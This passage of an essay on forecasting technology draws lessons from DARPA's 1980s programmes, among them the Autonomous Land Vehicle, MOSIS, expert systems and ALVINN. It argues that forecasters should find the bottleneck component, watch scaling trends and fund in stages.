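Gwern ends by asking what people are doing now that won't scale. A forecaster can start to answer this for a particular project by finding the component without which the rest is useless. For the Autonomous Land Vehicle, this was vision. A faster computer or a better chassis would have improved the vehicle, but it still could not have distinguished a shadow from the edge of the road. Progress on the other parts is weak evidence of when the whole will work, and averaging progress across all the parts can be badly misleading.

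Money can sometimes supply the missing component. University researchers in the 1980s had plenty of ideas for new chips but could not afford to manufacture them, so DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that combined many designs into one batch and returned finished chips for a few hundred dollars. The factories and the designs already existed, and researchers lacked only a cheap way to bring them together. Expert systems, however, needed an idea that nobody had, and in a case like that, a larger budget is weak evidence that success will come sooner.

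If the missing component is a method that already works on a small scale, a forecaster needs to know what happens when it is scaled up. A series of results on the same test can show this as the data, computing power or problem size increases, like the results speech researchers were collecting by the end of the decade. DARPA's estimates of rule counts and computer speeds were less useful because they did not show whether a system with 2,000 rules made better decisions than one with 500, or how much work each additional rule required.

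Such a series can still mislead, because a trend may stop, and it gives little indication of when a technology will be ready. A forecaster who saw ALVINN's early progress and correctly concluded that neural networks would one day drive cars might easily have expected them within ten years, and would have been wrong by more than a decade. Because of that uncertainty, funders have reason to start with small grants and increase them as results arrive, as Squires did with parallel computers. They also have reason to be careful about promising Congress a finished vehicle by a certain year.
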